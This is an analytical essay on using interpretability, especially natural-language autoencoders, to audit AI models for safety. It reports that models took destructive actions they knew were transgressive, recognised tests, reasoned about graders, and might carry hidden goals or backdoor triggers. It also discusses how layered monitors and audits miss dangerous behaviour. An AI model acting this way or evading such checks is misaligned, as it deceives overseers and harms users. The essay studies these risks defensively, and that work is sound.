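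In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. The actions themselves are the evidence of danger, while the interpretability finding helps in choosing a remedy, because teaching a model to recognize forbidden actions won't help much if it already recognizes them. But an internal representation of wrongdoing could also reflect the topic of the situation, just as a representation of testing can, so such a finding doesn't by itself show that the model was aware.

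Anthropic changed its overall risk estimate for a different reason. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic kept the estimate at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

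The main safety claim in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is that the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios and which Anthropic calls its most comprehensive alignment test. But as the result for Opus 4.7 shows, a high score isn't enough, because a model could improve its score either by behaving better or by getting better at recognising simulations. Suppressing the model's representation of being tested and repeating the audit would help to distinguish the two, and this may be the most useful thing interpretability can add to an assessment based on behaviour.

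Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low, but complains that such judgements are ultimately a matter of "vibes". A developer could answer part of this complaint by stating how its risk judgement would change if each interpretability finding were wrong. This would supply the reasoning linking evidence to claims, which Feakins and colleagues find missing from AI safety cases.

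### Is the effort worth it?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and said he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A common argument for this goal is that a deceptive AI can give testers the answers they want, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. If so, only a method that examines this processing could reliably detect the deception.

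The following month, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the mechanistic programme was unlikely to succeed. He compared AI models with the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short description captured the model, the model wouldn't need to be so large. A short explanation must therefore leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

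This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model, and against concluding from a short explanation that nothing dangerous remains. It is weaker against explanations of a single behaviour. For example, "Faulty translation pairs caused the language switching" is a short explanation that auditors could confirm without understanding the rest of Opus 4.6.

Hendrycks also concludes that a decade of interpretability research produced almost no practical benefit. He gives an example from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

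The 2026 audits are evidence against that conclusion, but they give the mechanistic programme only limited support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box". For the tool result, the mechanistic method confirmed an explanation that the NLA had suggested.

Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, which uses patterns across many neurons to detect or change traits such as honesty. Suppressing a model's representation of being tested is an example, and it produced one of the more important findings in the system cards. But steering vectors can fail on new kinds of input, so the objection about unusual cases applies here too.

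Neel Nanda, speaking for himself and not for Google DeepMind, thinks no current approach will give highly reliable safeguards (something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) against systems far more intelligent than people. He used to believe interpretability offered a way to achieve this. He now thinks people who argue for that view hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which also misses things and has no ground truth to be measured against. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

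Nanda still wants interpretability in a portfolio of defences, because an imperfect method adds value if its errors differ from the others'. For example, a probe that uses little compute could screen all of a model's conversations and pass suspicious ones to a slower monitor that uses more. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and the probe flags 90 of them along with 1% of the rest, or about 10,000. If the monitor recognises 90% of the dangerous conversations it reads, the system catches 81 of the 100.

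The monitor now reads only about 1% of the conversations, which saves money but catches fewer dangerous ones than the 90 it would have caught by reading them all. To catch more, the developer would have to let either method flag a conversation on its own. If their errors were independent, the two would then catch 99 of the 100, but the monitor would have to read every conversation. A developer who cites several layers of defence should therefore say which arrangement it uses. Adding a third independent layer with the same sensitivity would reach Nanda's 99.9%. But if even one in 100 dangerous conversations evades every layer for the same reason, adding more such layers cannot raise the detection rate above 99%.

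Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that mechanistic interpretability should be one part of a layered defence, not a guarantee of safety. They would let developers deploy most AI services on the basis of rigorously defined practical thresholds rather than a complete understanding of the model, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. They also ask developers to state exactly what they examined. For example, a team that examined only the components with the top 10% of attribution scores and found no deception circuit should limit its claim to those components.

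They also point out that much of the field assumes understanding a model makes it safer, which is largely untested. Testing this requires checking whether people could have done the same safety work equally well without interpretability. In the audit of the Haiku model, the NLA helped agents that had no training data to search, but added nothing for those searching only the pretraining documents. Interpretability may therefore be more useful to outside evaluators than to developers, since outsiders can rarely search the training data, but they would need access to the model's activations to use it.

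## How does a list of limitations decide which experiment comes next?

Auditors rarely have time to test everything that could be wrong with a finding. Anthropic's team had 24 hours for its first review of Mythos Preview, and a register for a single interpretability method can easily have eight or more entries. Which entry to test first depends on the claim the finding supports, because the same flaw can ruin one claim and barely affect another. Safety engineers have two established ways of working through such lists, starting either from the parts of a system or from the argument that the system is safe.

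### Starting from the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers write down how each part of a system could fail, what the failure would do to the whole system, what might cause it, and which check would catch it in time. The US military published a procedure for this in 1949, and carmakers still use versions of it. Traditionally, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the ratings. A sticking valve might score 9 × 2 × 7 = 126 and a faulty gauge 4 × 6 × 3 = 72, so engineers would address the valve first.

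Multiplying the ratings can mislead because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4 in any measurable sense, and a rare disaster (9 × 2 × 4) gets the same score, 72, as a frequent nuisance (3 × 6 × 4).

For an NLA, the parts would include the verbalizer, the reconstructor, the positions that auditors choose to read, and the model that grades the explanations. The blackmail test of Opus 4.6 provides an entry for the choice of positions. The sample can miss the passage where the model suspects a test, and if it does, the audit understates the model's awareness. Searching the transcript for written suspicions would catch the error.

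FMEA is less helpful when every part works as intended. For example, if someone takes a good reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true, the mistake is in the argument even though no part has failed.

### Starting from the argument

A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

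*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a method called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as people raise doubts about it and remove them. It distinguishes three types of defeater, which can be applied to the claim that a model reasoned about its grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used NLAs to find apparent cases of this while training Claude Opus 4.8, although the prompts never mentioned grading. Suppose the only evidence is an NLA explanation:

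- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as finding that the model behaves the same way when it has been told that nobody will grade the answer.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The verbalizer may have made up the remark about a grader.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the claim follows. The activation may represent grading as a topic without the model using it to choose an answer.

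Each calls for a different experiment: running the model without a grader, checking the activation with a second method, or intervening on it.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this approach to a fragment of an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The fragment had just seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component ($0.993^7 \approx 0.95$). They doubt that developers can reach that level, although an argument with several independent lines of support might need less confidence in each line.

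Developers therefore have to choose which doubts to work on. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by four factors: their effect on confidence in the main claim, their effect on the logic of the argument, the probability that they are right, and the effort needed to resolve them.

### A rule for choosing the next test

A simpler rule along these lines ranks experiments by

$$\text{score} = \frac{p \times d \times w}{c}$$

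where $p$ is the chance that the failure is present, $d$ is the damage it would do to the claim (from 0 for none to 1 for complete), $w$ is the power of the test (the chance that it detects the failure if the failure is present), and $c$ is the cost in weeks. The score is the expected damage that the test would uncover per week of work.

FMEA gives higher priority to failures that are hard to detect, while this rule gives lower priority to tests that are unlikely to detect anything. Both make sense, because FMEA ranks dangers and the rule ranks ways to spend time. A serious failure with a low score under this rule may mean that somebody should invent a better test.

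The example below applies the rule to three possible failures of an NLA, using invented numbers. The two claims are that the model reasoned about its grader and that the model has no hidden goal.

| Failure | Chance | Power | Weeks | Damage to "it reasoned about its grader" | Score | Damage to "it has no hidden goal" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden code | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 1.0 | 0.045 |
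| Confabulation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 | **0.54** | 0.05 | 0.027 |
| Unverbalizable content | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The claim about the grader depends on a sentence in the explanation, so it loses its support if the verbalizer made that sentence up. Information that the NLA can't express hardly matters here. The auditors' evidence for the claim about hidden goals is that no explanation mentions one. An invented detail would mostly cause false alarms, but a goal in a private code or in a form that the verbalizer can't put into words would go unnoticed. Confabulation is therefore the most important limitation for the claim about the grader and the least important for the claim about hidden goals.

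The power of 0.9 for hidden code assumes a good test, such as an independent reconstructor. A paraphrase test can miss codes made of false claims. If the test's power were only 0.3, hidden code would score 0.015 for the second claim and come last.

Dividing by the time each test takes can also lead to a poor plan when time is short. Suppose a team has exactly five weeks to examine the claim about hidden goals. If it followed the scores, it would test for a hidden code first. That would leave too little time for the five-week test for unverbalizable content, so it would check for confabulation instead. These two tests would take two weeks and uncover an expected 0.045 + 0.027 = 0.072 units of damage, while the five-week test would uncover an expected 0.15. The team should therefore compare whole plans that fit the available time.

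Each result changes the chances. If the test for a hidden code never gives false alarms and finds nothing, the chance of a code falls from 5% to about 0.5%, and there is little reason to repeat it. If the test for unverbalizable content misses half the cases, a clean result reduces the chance only from 30% to about 18%. The claim about hidden goals would still be in serious doubt after five weeks of work.

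### What the NLA studies took up

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a paper describing limitations of NLAs, and two of the later studies explicitly start from it. In September, Lek and colleagues followed up on the expectation in that paper that training would reduce confabulation, which had not happened. In November, Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce two weaknesses they cited from the May paper, false claims and the resources needed to read long transcripts. Mossing co-wrote both papers, so the November results shouldn't count as fully independent.

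Other studies addressed limitations on the list, though they may not have started from it. By September, Zhang and Turner had studied the influence of the warm start, and Dingeto had tested individual claims. Torrielli and colleagues worked on choosing which positions to read. They cite a different paper, by Jakkli and colleagues, for the objection that a verbalizer may only be paraphrasing the nearby text. In October, Denamganaï tested for a private dialect and for the ability to reject false claims, while Šekrst and Geld questioned whether good reconstruction supports an explanation at all.

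The May paper also said that NLAs seemed to work on fine-tuned versions of their target models, but that its researchers had not studied this carefully. Torrielli and colleagues tested this on 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. NLAs trained for the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also found that NLAs can be reused on fine-tuned models.

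The register below summarises the position in November 2026. It leaves out the field for affected methods because all its entries concern NLAs, and it adds a field for remaining work.

| Failure | False belief | Test, and what counts as failure | Result so far | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden code | "The plain meaning accounts for the reconstruction" | Use an independent reconstructor; fails if it can't use claims that the original one depends on | Codes in all five standard runs with small models; little sign of one when researchers reworded large NLAs' explanations | Train a separate reconstructor for the same large target model |
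| Confabulation | "This detail is true" | Compare claims with the source text; fails if many lack support | Failed: 76–93% of claims in four released NLAs (Lek and colleagues) | Check claims about the model's intentions, which the text can't settle |
| Copying the input | "The explanation adds to the transcript" | Rebuild the activation from the last few words alone; fails if this does about as well | FVE of 0.64 from 12 tokens, but the standard NLA quotes only short passages (Bazzani and Mossing) | Report this baseline for each new NLA |
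| Verbalizer's own knowledge | "The target model represented this" | Teach a fact only to the verbalizer; fails if it attributes the fact to the target | Failed for an older type of verbalizer (Li and colleagues) | Repeat with an NLA |
| Unverbalizable content | "No explanation mentions a trigger, so there is none" | Plant a trigger that a probe can detect; fails if explanations omit it | No direct test in the studies above | Run the test, then find out whether the NLA lacks the ability or the incentive |
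| Wrong layer | "The goal is absent" | Read other layers; fails if one of them reveals it | Failed on the altered Haiku 3.5; reading 28 layers helped with some secret words | Try it on goals that nobody has located beforehand |
| Unread positions | "We checked the transcript" | Compare a sample with a full reading; fails if the sample misses a known threat | A 5% sample kept most of the success on three of four datasets (Torrielli and colleagues) | Try threats of an unfamiliar kind |
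| Leftovers from the warm start | "This theme comes from the target model" | Add a false theme to the summaries; fails if it survives training | A constant theme disappeared; falsehoods that varied with the text mostly survived (Zhang and Turner) | Test a theme linked to evaluation, such as calling every exam question an AI test |

Confabulation has received the most attention. That focus suits auditors, who mostly use NLA explanations to find things to investigate. A test of unverbalizable content would be more useful to someone who wanted to claim that a model has no hidden goal.

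A disappointing result can also suggest what to try next. Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why explanations can lack useful information even after more training. If the activation doesn't contain the information, a better verbalizer won't help. If the activation contains it but the reward doesn't favour mentioning it, researchers need to change the reward. If the reward already favours it but the verbalizer hasn't learned to report it, better training may be enough. They think the third reason may apply to secret words and artificially added concepts, because scores on both kept improving for most of training. A probe that finds the information in the activation would rule out the first reason, so it makes sense to try one before working on the verbalizer.

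### The turn to proxy tasks

In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a different way of choosing experiments. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for problems they can't yet test. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents the same change as a way to ground research in tests on current models.

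Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 example in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it. The task stands in for finding a goal that arose naturally in a future model. It also lets researchers compare techniques, because each team used different ones. Tasks like this can replace a guess in the register about a test's power with a measurement, at least for planted flaws.

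One objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. This has already happened with reconstruction as a proxy for useful explanations. Bazzani and Mossing recommend a wide range of evaluations. Keeping some of them out of development would also help, because nobody could then tune a method to them.

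A commenter on the DeepMind team's post also objects that people can hardly ever say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and imagines Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. The objection applies to the ranking rule too, because an exploratory project has no listed failure to test and so gets no score, even if it might reveal an entirely new kind of failure. A research group can set aside part of its time for such work, but the rule can't be used to decide how much.

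Supporters of ambitious interpretability, such as Gao (2025), also want measurable progress. According to Barez and colleagues, Gao proposes starting with loose measures of how faithful an explanation is and tightening them as methods improve. Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach to teams that need safety measures soon, and the ambitious one to those whose long-term aim is to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. That is reasonable advice, but current tools are far from explaining a large model completely. A developer deciding on a release next month will have to use proxy tasks, and doing well on them doesn't justify a guarantee. Barez and colleagues also want funders to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the same money. The same comparison makes sense for a single experiment. Removing any mention of a grader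 and running the model again may take an afternoon and reveal more than a week of work on the NLA.

### How a register can mislead

The people who built a system or method are poorly placed to list everything wrong with it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore treats two general doubts as defeaters in their own right: that the case omits some hazards, and that personal bias has affected it. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws in the argument.

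Some failures also come to light only with experience. A register based on the May paper might not have included the risk of training an NLA for too long, which emerged in the November study. A team that read only papers about NLAs could overlook the random-network control, which exposed problems with probes and SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further controls that take little effort, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained version.

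The probabilities are another weakness, because nobody has measured the chance that a large NLA contains a hidden code. Writing 0.05 in a table can make a guess look like a finding. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but say that trying to can improve a safety case. They propose using several language models as a panel of experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But the models could all make the same mistake, since they learn from similar text.

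A team can instead use a range and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the chance of a hidden code is anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. For the claim about the grader, the hidden code's score then runs from 0.002 to 0.036, far below the 0.54 for confabulation, so the team should check for confabulation first. For the claim about hidden goals, the score runs from 0.009 to 0.18. The hidden code could come first or last in that range, so the team should say that the rule can't determine the order.

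Finally, a team can close an entry too early. After the paraphrase and translation tests in May, a team could easily have marked hidden codes as resolved, but Dingeto then found a kind that such tests can miss. Gohar and colleagues designed their cards partly to prevent this error. After reviewing 46 papers, they drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including the reason for dismissing it, the risk that remains, and the events that should prompt another review. For the hidden-code entry, those events could include a longer training run, a new reward or a report of a code in another NLA. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two systems, neither a language model, and haven't yet studied whether reviewers make better decisions with them.

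They also warn that poor documentation lets developers game an audit. A developer could fill a register with trivial doubts and report that it had resolved 20 of the 22. If one of the two unresolved doubts is that the NLA can't express a backdoor's trigger, the claim that the model has no backdoor is still unsupported.
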